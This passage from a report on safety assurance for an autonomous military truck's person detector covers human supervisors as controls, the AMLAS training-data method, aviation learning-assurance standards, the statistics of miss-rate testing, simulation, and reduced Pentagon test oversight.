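Soldiers may respond by switching the scanner off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. If soldiers disable the scanner for 10 percent of their driving, then even without any dust the expected number of people hit each year is

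2 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.22,

or 11 times the original 0.02.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. To find out what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The army could run a similar trial in which experienced drivers brake for dummies as late as they find comfortable.

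The right balance depends on how much harm a false stop does. Elevator doors can be allowed to reopen more often than necessary because people can nearly always take the stairs. A false stop on a depot road delays the truck by about a minute, but on a road under fire it could get people killed. The army may therefore want a different setting for each, with a named officer responsible for choosing between them. Auto GCAS similarly has a mode with smaller safety margins for low-level flying.

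### When a human supervisor counts as a control

Program offices often list a remote operator as another protection. The precepts support giving operators a way to take control and abort the mission, but only where "appropriate and feasible". They also suggest that the abort command may need its own pathway, so that the failure that makes an abort necessary doesn't also block the command. A stop button lets the operator send a command, but the army also needs evidence that operators will press it in time.

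Time is the first obstacle. An operator cannot know that the detector has missed someone until the truck fails to brake at 20 meters. The brakes need the last 11.6 meters, which leaves

(20 − 11.6) / 8.3 ≈ 1 second

for the operator to notice, decide and press the button, for the signal to travel, and for the brakes to respond. An operator who reacted as soon as a person became visible at 50 meters would have 4.6 seconds, but would then be braking for everyone, which is driving and not supervising.

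The second obstacle is overreliance. People tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect and then lose trust quickly when it makes mistakes, according to research that Hobbs and colleagues cite. At the target miss rate, each truck misses one person a year and handles about 1,000 other encounters correctly. An operator could work for months without seeing a failure and then have one second to respond to one.

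The F-16 rescue shows how little an alert observer may be able to do. The student's instructor, an expert watching from another aircraft, recognized the danger and called for a recovery three times, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Cockpit warnings also sounded. None of this helped, because the student was unconscious and the instructor had only a radio. This is a single dramatic case, so it cannot show how often supervision works.

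The army should measure its operators as it would a sensor. On a closed track, testers could switch off the detector's output at unannounced moments late in a long shift, with a dummy in the truck's path. They would record how often the truck stops in time and give the operator credit for that share only. Suppose it is 30 percent. If the operator watches the same camera feed as the detector, the credit does not apply in blinding dust, so the expected number of people hit is

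2 × (0.95 × 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.11

a year, barely below the 0.12 without an operator.

A human operator should not count as a safeguard if the failure becomes visible too late to act on, if the operator has only the same inputs as the failed component, or if nobody has measured how operators respond under realistic conditions. Operators can still be valuable for slower decisions, such as whether a parked truck may move again or whether a convoy should set out in a dust storm.

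### Where no simple check exists

Run-time assurance works for the truck because distance is measurable and stopping is usually safe. Many AI outputs don't meet these conditions. An infusion pump's software can enforce a maximum dose of, say, 40 milligrams, which would block an order for 400 milligrams but allow 40 for a patient who needs 4.

Even a crude limit is hard to find for a diagnosis. Any check that could tell a tumor from a harmless shadow would itself be a diagnostic system, about as difficult to verify as the one it checks. A second model trained on similar scans might make the same mistakes for the same reasons. Neither answer is a safe default, since a false "clear" delays treatment and a false "tumor" can lead to unnecessary surgery. A hospital can send low-confidence scans to a radiologist, but this won't catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

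The targeting program that Lugo and Davis invented has the same weakness. A simple check could block any recommended strike inside a no-strike zone, but it could not establish that a vehicle outside the zone belongs to the enemy. The human operator who makes the final decision is an effective control only if they have independent information and enough time to use it, because otherwise they are relying on the output they are supposed to check.

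Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements, because the extra parts add cost, can fail themselves and give attackers more to target. A simple controller would meet the requirements on the fenced depot road.

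## Checking the training data and the training process

A backup brake limits the harm when the detector misses a person, but the number of misses depends on how the supplier trained the detector. If it overlooks people lying down, the supplier has to change the images, the labels or the training settings, rather than correct a line of code. The army therefore needs to inspect the images, labels and settings.

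The University of York publishes a method for this work called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages, each of which ends with a written argument for the assurance case. The stages produce 34 pieces of evidence in total, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

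| Stage | What the supplier produces | What the army should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the detector, given the rest of the truck | The hazard behind each requirement, and any credit for the scanner or operator |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness | Why a detector within these limits would let the truck stop in time |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate datasets and a log of how the supplier made them | Counts for each combination of conditions, and the reason for any gap |
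| 4. Training | The model, a development log and internal test results | How many versions the supplier trained, and why it chose this one |
| 5. Verification | Results for every requirement, on data the developers never saw | Who held that data, and the misses in each condition |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the model inside the truck, and a log of expected errors | Results from the truck's own computer, and the truck's response to each kind of error |

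### From the hazard to the image

A supplier following AMLAS starts from the hazard analysis and assumes it is correct. If the analysts never thought of the soldier who kneels in front of a stopped truck, the supplier could complete all six stages without discovering the problem.

In the second stage, engineers turn a requirement for the truck into one they can measure on the detector's output. In Hawkins and colleagues' example for a pedestrian crossing, the box around a person may be no more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The requirements must also cover robustness, such as detecting people whatever their pose.

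Mistakes are easy to make in this step. Suppose the truck's camera takes 10 images a second, and the driving computer brakes only if the detector reports a person in most of the last five. This prevents a single bad image from stopping the truck, but a decision can take half a second, and the truck travels 4 meters in that time. For the computer to command braking at 20 meters, the detector has to start finding people at 24. The delay can also exceed the contract's limit of 0.3 seconds for people who first appear closer than 20 meters.

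### Four requirements for the truck's data

The detector learns what a person looks like only from examples, so the supplier needs requirements for the examples too. AMLAS has four kinds, which for the truck might read:

> For relevance, every image shall come from the camera model fitted to the truck, at its mounting height, on the types of route in Annex A. For completeness, the data shall show people standing, walking, crouching and lying down; by day, at dusk and at night; in clear air, rain and dust; in full view and partly hidden. Each combination shall include at least 200 separate encounters. For accuracy, two people shall label each image independently, and a third shall settle any disagreement. Each box shall cover the whole person, including parts hidden by grass or equipment. For balance, at least 15 percent of the people in the training data shall be lying down, and at least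 25 percent shall appear at night.

The balance requirement deliberately makes the proportions in the data differ from those the trucks will encounter. Only two in 1,000 of the people they encounter are lying down, so a dataset of 50,000 people in natural proportions would include 100 who are lying down. The completeness requirement covers 18 combinations of light, weather and concealment, so there would be only five or six of these people for each combination.

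A dataset can also be large and still leave out much of the population. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Its reported accuracy was impressive, but 93.6 percent of the patients in its training data were male. That percentage would have been more useful than the overall accuracy to a hospital deciding whether to use the model for women.

### Finding a gap

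The four postures, three light levels, three kinds of weather and two degrees of concealment make 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The army should ask for a count of encounters in each. Here is part of such a count, with invented figures for people who are partly hidden at night:

| Posture | Clear air | Rain | Dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1,240 | 410 | 230 |
| Walking | 1,510 | 460 | 260 |
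| Crouching | 320 | 215 | 40 |
| Lying down | 280 | 205 | 0 |

The training data has no examples of a partly hidden person lying in dust at night, even though the supplier could truthfully say that it includes thousands of people at night, thousands in dust and thousands lying down. This is one of the worst gaps to have, because dust can also blind the scanner.

The supplier could fill the gap in the data by placing dummies on a closed track and driving past them in real dust. It could also add artificial dust to existing images, but would then have to show that the artificial dust looks enough like real dust. If neither is practical, the army can remove night driving in dust from the operating envelope.

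There are soon too many combinations to check each one. If the army also distinguishes adults from children, uniforms from civilian clothes, temperate from desert terrain and three types of route, the 72 combinations become 1,728. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have gaps, and expect the developer to list them and explain why they are tolerable. The rarity of a case is a poor explanation if someone could die in it.

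### How bad labels and repeated images hide misses

A test counts a miss only where a label marks a person. Suppose the test images contain 10,000 people, and the labelers overlook 100 of them, mostly in dust or shadow. The detector misses nine of the 9,900 people with labels and 50 of the 100 without. Its measured miss rate is

9 / 9,900 = 1 in 1,100,

which meets the target. The true rate is

59 / 10,000 = 1 in 170,

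at which the trucks would hit about 12 people a year instead of two.

Wrongly labeling objects as people in the test data can make a good detector look bad. If 20 of 10,000 boxes labeled as people contain a bush instead, a perfect detector that ignores the bushes appears to miss one person in 500. Label errors therefore have to be much rarer than the misses the test is meant to count.

More careful labeling can considerably reduce a model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which three specialists first labeled each image by majority vote, then settled their differences by adjudication. The same model made 30 percent fewer errors with the adjudicated labels than with the majority-vote labels.

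Adjudication doesn't help if none of the labelers can see the person. On a closed track, the army knows where it put each dummy and can use those positions to label the images. For images from real routes, someone should review the detector's apparent false alarms, because some will be people the labelers missed.

Repeated images cause a different error. A truck that films a soldier for five seconds collects 50 nearly identical images. If the supplier shuffles all its images before dividing them into training and test sets, images of most soldiers end up in both. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the developers or the model before the test.

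Suppose 90 percent of the test encounters have a near-duplicate in the training set. The detector misses one in 10,000 of those people, whom it has effectively memorized, and one in 200 of the others. The measured rate is

0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/200 ≈ 1 in 1,700.

On the road every encounter is new, so the detector misses one person in 200 and the trucks hit 10 people a year.

The supplier should therefore assign each drive entirely to either the training set or the test set, and make sure no soldier or location appears in both. The army's private test set avoids the leak only if it differs enough from the training data. If the army films it at the supplier's training ground, with the same soldiers on the same afternoon, the results will again overstate the system's performance.

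### Training, verification and deployment

The development log should record every important choice the supplier makes in training, such as how high a score must be before the detector reports a person. It should also show how often the supplier used its internal test set. A supplier that trains 50 versions and keeps the one that scores best on that set is partly selecting for luck, so the chosen version will probably do worse on new images.

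Verification uses a third dataset, which the developers must not see. If they knew which images the detector had failed on, they could train it to pass those images without fixing the underlying weakness. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic conditions in which the detector might break. The detector's average miss rate will be higher on such a difficult set than on the road, so the army should calculate the overall miss rate from the rate in each condition and the mix of encounters in Annex B.

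In deployment, engineers check that the model still works on the truck's hardware and that the truck can tolerate the model's mistakes. One way to tolerate them is to take a majority vote over several images. If the detector is right in 80 percent of images and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five images is right 94 percent of the time. But dust that hides a person in one image usually hides them in the next, so the real improvement is smaller.

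### What the National Academies would change

A supplier can use AMLAS with its existing training method, but the National Academies committee wants to change the method. Developers would choose the data so that the model reaches a specified accuracy in each scenario, instead of minimizing the average error.

To find out how much data that takes, engineers train on increasing amounts and plot the error, which gives a learning curve. Suppose the detector misses one in 50 people lying down after training on 10,000 of them, and one in 100 after training on 40,000. If each fourfold increase keeps halving the miss rate, the contract's limit of one in 500 requires

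10,000 × 10² = 1,000,000

examples. At that price, the army may prefer to spend some of the money on a better scanner. The committee describes the accuracy target as exactly this kind of trade-off between the cost of data and the cost of handling errors elsewhere.

Engineers can also make some errors count more during training. The earlier formula for the average error becomes

L(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ ℓ( f(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ ),

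where *c*ᵢ is the weight given to image *i*. The truck hits half of the people it misses who are lying down, compared with one in 20 of the others, so their images might get a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1.

The detector's confidence scores need checking as well. Of the boxes it scores at 0.99, 99 percent should contain a person. If only 90 percent do, the score is not a sound basis for deciding when the truck should slow down.

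Testers should also look for shortcuts. If every image of someone lying down includes the same blue exercise mat, the detector may have learned to recognize the mat instead of the person. To check, testers can paste the person onto a different background, or remove the person and leave the mat, and see whether the output changes.

The committee also wants the separate verification team to write its own data requirements. If several teams working independently produce similar requirements, their agreement suggests the requirements are sound, though the teams could still have missed the same thing.

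Even so, the committee does not consider today's learned components good enough for safety-critical use, partly because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight. The committee's approach should help with rare conditions that someone has listed, but it may not help with those nobody has thought of.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators are trying to turn similar ideas into rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term learning assurance for the planned work that shows developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and handle inputs that were not in its training data.

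Engineers draw the process as a W, which is two Vs side by side. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a version for a planned joint standard. In that version, the first V covers data, training and verification of the model, and the second covers turning the model into aircraft software and testing it again. Testing in the second V would catch a detector that worked well on the supplier's computers but got worse when engineers pruned it to fit the truck's computer.

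American and European standards bodies are writing a joint standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324. The first ballot on the American side drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and the bodies were then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. The agency published a first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The army can borrow from these documents, but its contract would have to name a specific draft.

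The draft standard covers only models that learn from labeled examples (supervised learning) and do not adapt in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) likewise plans to begin with what it calls "learned" AI and address "learning" AI later. EASA's guidance separates training from operation and focuses on a fixed model under version control.

In June, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present. The proposal does not by itself allow models that learn in flight, because developers can train a model by reinforcement and then freeze it. The truck's detector would satisfy the restriction on learning during use, as long as the army treats every retrained version as a new model.

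The limit on severity is a bigger obstacle. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft standard goes no higher than level C, and EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B. If the scheme applied to trucks, a detector that was the only protection against killing someone would probably exceed the limit.

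### Does a disciplined process make a safe detector?

A supplier could produce all 34 pieces of AMLAS evidence and still deliver a detector that misses one person in 50. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is similarly concerned that the draft joint standard emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties they can measure on that model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

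Some of the process requirements may also be impossible to check. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all.

Process evidence can narrow what testing has to show. In the near-duplicate example, a measured miss rate of one in 1,700 could come from a detector that performs that well or from one that misses one person in 200. If records show that the supplier kept whole drives separate between training and test data, the army can rule out one reason for doubting the figure. Testers can also use the count of combinations to decide where to put their dummies. But neither record gives the miss rate, so testers still have to measure it.

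In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that an AI tool in an aviation organization may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without that check. Nobody can check a person detector on every image it might receive, which is a good reason to examine how the supplier made it.

The evidence that process matters is mostly indirect. The retinal study shows that a better labeling procedure can substantially change the measured error, and the kidney model is an example of how a simple check of the data can reveal a weakness that overall accuracy does not. Neither shows that following a whole process such as AMLAS makes a system safer. A direct test would have several teams build the same detector, half using AMLAS, and compare the detectors on people who were not in any team's data.

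Regulators' decisions show how far they trust process and test evidence together. The FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its data and its training. But the network is at level D and the pilot makes the decision, so the case is weak evidence of how regulators would treat a detector that controls a truck's brakes. The international committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on how to assure learned components at levels A and B.

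*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that the rest of a system should compensate for a component with weak assurance. The army should therefore keep the scanner even if the supplier's records are good. If the records are poor, the army should also rely on its own test results and give the supplier's little weight.

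## Testing before fielding, and how much testing can prove

Testers have to count how many people the detector misses, because even careful training records do not show this. They test in four settings, each more realistic and more expensive than the one before: the detector alone on stored images, the detector connected to the truck's other equipment, a complete truck on a track, and trucks operated by ordinary soldiers.

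Much of the official advice comes from the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams. The rules for the trial with soldiers are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the test manual that shaped the truck's contract. Program offices must follow the manual, but the guidebook is only advice. The *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2026) is a companion to the 2025 guidebook and covers autonomous systems such as the truck.

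### The four settings

Testers start with stored images, including the private set that the supplier never sees. Under the manual, that set should grow over time and allow for faulty inputs, such as images taken through a muddy lens.

According to the guidebook, test results may not apply to unfamiliar conditions if the test images resemble the training images too closely. If the images differ too much, the detector can fail without anyone learning much from the failure. Researchers are still working on ways to measure this similarity. The manual suggests checking whether the test data include the combinations of conditions that occur in use, so the army can at least repeat its count of posture, light and weather on the test images.

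Testers also need to know what the supplier trained a detector to do well. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose developers are paid to make it catch as many attacks as possible. Training then penalizes missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be useful.

Next, engineers connect the detector to the truck in stages. They might run it in a fully simulated truck, then on the real computer with simulated camera images, then in a prototype, and finally in a truck built to the production design. If performance drops, they have only a few recent changes to investigate. For a truck with a backup stop, the guidebook has testers check that the monitor detects when it needs to act, that control passes to the backup and returns quickly enough, and that the two systems do not interfere with each other. For example, if the backup brakes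 hard, the truck's nose could dip and point the camera at the ground.

Testers drive complete trucks at dummies on the track and compare the results with the contract. Reviewers then hold a readiness review to decide whether the truck can go to soldiers. They look at the remaining risks, any behavior nobody can explain, and cases where a small change in conditions caused a large change in performance. The soldiers cannot take part until a safety official issues a release.

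The last trial should use representative soldiers, not engineers, contractors or a hand-picked "golden" crew. Under the manual, testers examine whether the soldiers can interpret the truck's actions, whether they notice and react to unexpected behavior, and whether the instructions are good enough. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a truck could detect almost every person and still fail this trial because it stops so often that convoys break up. In traditional Air Force practice, a system that fails goes back to developmental testing, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

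### How many encounters without a miss

Suppose the detector misses a fraction *p* of the people it meets, and the result of one encounter does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The army wants a test so long that a detector missing one person in 1,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through by luck. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

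*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

After 2,995 encounters with no miss, the army can state with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 1,000. To show at the same confidence that the miss rate is at most some small *p*, the number of encounters needed without a miss, *n*, is about 3/*p*.

The 95 percent means that a detector worse than the target would pass the test less than one time in 20. It is not the chance that this particular detector meets the target, which also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the test.

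The formula works no matter how erratic the detector is, as long as testers draw the encounters at random from the mix in Annex B. That is an advantage over design of experiments, a standard method in which testers pick a limited number of conditions and estimate performance between them. The guidebook warns that this method tends to make learned components look more predictable than they are, because their performance can change abruptly between tested conditions.

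Encounters on a track are rarely independent, however. If a truck passes ten dummies in one run, the same low sun may hide several of them. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if the results within a run are unrelated and 1 if all ten are always the same. With *m* encounters per run and a correlation of ρ, the army has to multiply the number of encounters by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

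if the correlation is 0.2. The test grows to 2,995 × 2.8 = 8,386 encounters, or 839 runs. The adjustment is approximate, and testers cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no misses. They could estimate it from an earlier version of the detector that missed more people.

Each condition needs its own tests, because clean results for people standing in daylight cannot make up for too few encounters with people lying in dust. If Annex B lists eight conditions, such as people lying down and people at night, and the contract allows one miss in 500 in each, then each condition needs 1,497 independent encounters. All eight need 11,976, or about 33,500 after the correction for runs. If the contract allowed only one miss in 1,000 in each condition, each would need the full 2,995 before that correction.

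This much testing is still practical. If a run takes 20 minutes and five trucks work eight hours a day, the 33,500 encounters take about 28 days. The army should plan for longer, because it will have to wait for dust, rain and darkness.

### The chance of rejecting a good detector

A test that allows no misses is hard on suppliers. A detector that misses only one person in 10,000, ten times better than the target, would still fail the 2,995-encounter test about one time in four. Testers can reduce that risk by running a longer test that allows a miss or two:

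| Misses allowed | Independent encounters | Chance of passing if the detector misses 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

All three tests give the army the same protection against a detector that misses one in 1,000. The supplier will probably need to build a detector several times better than the contract requires, and bidders should know this when they set their prices.

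The army has to choose a row before testing begins. If it starts with the first row and moves to the second after a miss, a bad detector gets another chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95 percent. The same problem arises if the supplier adjusts the detector after a failure and retests it on the same encounters.

### Why strikes are too rare to count

Testers can establish the miss rate in weeks, but the army cares about how often trucks hit people. With a laser scanner that catches 99 percent of the detector's misses, and no dust that blinds both, the trucks were expected to hit 0.02 people a year. The fleet drives 20,000 hours a year, so that is one strike per million hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher, the army would have to drive about three million hours without hitting anyone, which would take the fleet 150 years.

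| Claim | Testing needed with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most one miss in 1,000 encounters | 2,995 independent encounters |
| At most one false stop in 100 hours | 300 hours of driving |
| At most one strike per million hours | 3 million hours, or 150 years of fleet use |
| At most 0.001 people hit per truck over its life | 22.5 million hours, or 1,125 years of fleet use |

The truck's risk rating falls from High to Serious at the rate in the last row. No trial can measure a rate that low directly, so an official who accepts a Serious risk is relying on other evidence.

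NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. By the calculation used for the truck, one computer would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing to show that it meets this target. Testing thousands of copies at once reduces the calendar time but not the total hours needed.

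They also examined methods that were supposed to need less testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures programmers have already found and fixed, but they still need far too much testing to establish such low failure rates. In another method, several teams write the same program separately and the system chooses its output by majority vote among the versions. This works well if the versions fail independently, but experiments cannot establish independence at the required level.

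The truck has the same difficulty. The army might try to avoid the 150-year test by measuring each step separately and multiplying:

2 encounters an hour × 1/1,000 missed by the detector × 1/100 missed by the scanner × 1/20 hit = one per million hours.

To show that the scanner fails for at most one in 100 of the people whom the detector misses, testers need 299 such people. At the target miss rate, the trucks would have to meet about 299,000 people to find that many, which would take the fleet more than seven years. Testers could instead find missed people among stored images and recreate those scenes on the track. If they test the scanner on ordinary dummies, they are assuming that the two sensors fail independently. That assumption matters because, in the earlier example, dust that blinded both sensors raised the number of strikes sixfold.

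Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone with no prior view of a system's failure rate should expect after seeing it run without failure for *t*₀ hours. Treating every possible rate as equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failure is

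*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A clean record therefore gives only an even chance of another clean period of the same length. If the trucks drive 1,000 hours in trials without hitting anyone, the chance of a first year in service without a strike is

1,000 / (1,000 + 20,000) ≈ 5 percent.

That is too pessimistic for the truck, because the army knows something about how the truck's sensors and brakes work. But most of the confidence in a very low strike rate then has to come from that knowledge rather than from the trials.

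### Adding evidence from before the test

With Bayesian methods, the army can use what it already knows to state how probable each possible miss rate is before the test, then update those probabilities with the results.

Suppose the detector is either good, missing one person in 10,000, or bad, missing one in 200. An official who trusts the supplier's records gives it a 10 percent chance of being bad, while a skeptical colleague says 50 percent. Testers then run 500 independent encounters without a miss. A good detector would do this 95 percent of the time and a bad one 8 percent of the time. For the trusting official, the probability that the detector is bad falls to

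(0.1 × 0.08) / (0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1 percent.

For the skeptic it falls to about 8 percent.

This test is only a sixth as long as the original, partly because the calculation behind it assumes that the detector is one of two kinds. A detector that misses one person in 800 fails the contract but would pass this test more than half the time, and neither official's calculation includes such a detector. The prior probabilities should cover all plausible miss rates, and the army should show how the answer changes with more pessimistic priors.

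Earlier results also have to be relevant. A clean test of the previous detector on the same routes deserves some credit, but almost none should go to a test that reused near-duplicates of the training images.

The method helps much less with strikes. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that the trucks hit one person per million hours and sees a 10 percent chance that they hit one per 100,000 hours. After 10,000 hours without a strike, the probability of the worse rate is still 9 percent. Trucks with either rate would usually get through a trial of that length without a strike, so the trial provides very little evidence about which rate is correct.

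### Simulation

In a simulator, testers can place millions of virtual people in front of the truck, including children running into the road. The guidebook quotes a Defense Science Board study that recommends simulating thousands of cases and then using real tests to confirm that the simulated and real systems behave alike in extreme cases.

The results depend on how well the simulator represents the truck and its surroundings. Ideally, it runs the detector's actual software, in real time, on the processor the truck uses. The delays in the camera, computer and brakes have to be realistic, and so do the images, including details that people would not notice but that the detector may have learned to use. The contract also has to give the army the rights to run the supplier's software this way.

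Running more simulated encounters does not correct a wrong assumption. Suppose a million of them produce 500 misses, a rate of one in 2,000. The simulated dust is too thin, though, and in real dust, which accounts for 2 percent of encounters, the detector misses one person in ten. The true miss rate is then

0.98 × 1/2,000 + 0.02 × 1/10 ≈ 1/400,

five times the simulated one and well above the contract's limit.

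Testers can look for errors like this by recreating track encounters in the simulator. They will see too few misses for a useful comparison, but they can compare how far away the detector first reports each dummy. If it reports a real dummy in dust at 22 meters and the simulated one at 35, the simulator makes detection in dust too easy.

Simulation is most useful where real tests are missing, but testers cannot check it there. The guidebook states that existing methods cannot validate a simulation in conditions with no live data if the system's behavior may change abruptly in those conditions. It also states that simulations are not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions. The manual is more permissive and allows simulation to complement live data once the simulation has been verified, validated and accredited (approved by an official for a specific use).

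For the truck, simulation is good evidence about conditions between those tested on the track, such as a dummy at 25 meters when the tests used 20 and 30. Testers should still check a few of these simulated conditions on the track. Simulation is weak evidence about a type of dust or terrain that the trucks have never driven through.

### Searching for failures

Testing on random encounters is an inefficient way to find rare weaknesses, so the guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers search for failures and use the result of each test to choose the next. If the detector's confidence drops as the sun gets lower, the search program lowers the sun further, then changes the person's posture, and continues until the detector misses someone.

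Suppose a search finds that the detector misses 30 percent of people who are lying with their feet toward the camera at dusk. Drivers' records suggest that one encounter in 20,000 is like this. The fleet has two such encounters a year, and since a truck hits half of the people it misses who are lying down, the expected number of people hit is

2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3

a year without a backup, or 4.5 over the life of the fleet. A random test of 2,995 encounters has only about a 4 percent chance of producing even one miss of this kind.

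A search finds examples of failures but does not measure how common they are. Fifty misses in 5,000 scenes do not mean a miss rate of 1 percent, because the program was designed to pick difficult scenes. Someone has to estimate separately how often each kind of scene occurs on real routes. Finding no misses does not prove safety either, because the program can vary only what its designers included. If they never modeled a person carrying a ladder, the search will not find that the detector misses such people.

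The guidebook notes that several automated tools of this kind need an accredited simulator, so errors in the simulator also affect the search results. Testers should reproduce the most serious failures on the track before asking the supplier to fix them. After the fix, they need new encounters to check that it worked.

### Who is left to test independently

The supplier wants the truck to pass, and the program office wants it delivered on time, so someone else should decide whether the tests are adequate. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, one of the military's main test agencies, would probably run the trial with soldiers. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such trials, but the director's office has shrunk considerably since May 2025.

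The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense, based the changes on an internal review. The review had found redundant and non-essential functions that no statute required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The memorandum limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support and stated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

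The office lost most of its civilian staff and has since recovered only some of the posts. A table in GAO's June 2026 report lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Posts for land and expeditionary warfare, the area most relevant to an army truck, went from 19 to 4 and then to 5. A letter from members of the congressional armed services committees, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), also cites the GAO report but gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, which fits press reports that nearly 100 posts were lost.

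The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed to the removals, so the staff cuts may not explain all of them. Based on the posts in GAO's table, the number of programs per civilian post rose from about three to nearly four.

According to GAO, the reorganization streamlined some processes. But when the support contract stopped, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months and lost some of the secure rooms where they review classified programs. Staff also told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These are the views of people whose office had just been cut, and GAO did not identify any weapon fielded with a defect because of the changes.

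By May 2026, the office had not submitted the report Congress had requested on how the cuts affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The August letter said that the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts and that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. Those reports are one of the few places where another buyer could learn how a fielded system had performed in tests.

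The department's concern about speed is reasonable. In June 2025, 79 of its major programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability. Programs often blame their delays on problems found in testing, but GAO argued in December 2025 that these problems tend to begin with unrealistic plans, which less testing would not fix.

In its December report, GAO compared the department's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and collecting user feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but the policies for major capabilities and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. This is a particular problem for learned components, because suppliers develop them in repeated cycles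 and need to retest each version.

GAO made 13 recommendations to bring the policies into line. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter, it had not yet carried out any of them. In a November 2025 memorandum, the Secretary had ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements so that weapons reach troops sooner. GAO had already sent its draft to the department by then and did not assess the memorandum's effects.

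The law requires the Pentagon office to approve operational test plans for major defense programs, but 40 trucks would be very unlikely to cost enough to qualify. If the army buys them through the middle tier, outside oversight is also unlikely. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to GAO figures in the August letter. The program office should therefore ask the Army Test and Evaluation Command to hold the private test images, set the number of encounters and permitted misses in advance, and report the results for each condition directly to the official who will accept the risk.

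## Building the assurance case and accepting the remaining risk

By the end of testing, the army has hazard ratings, training records and test reports that may run to thousands of pages. The official who signs to accept the truck's remaining risk has to know whether this evidence shows that the truck is safe enough. An assurance case is the written argument that links the evidence to that conclusion. When it covers only safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

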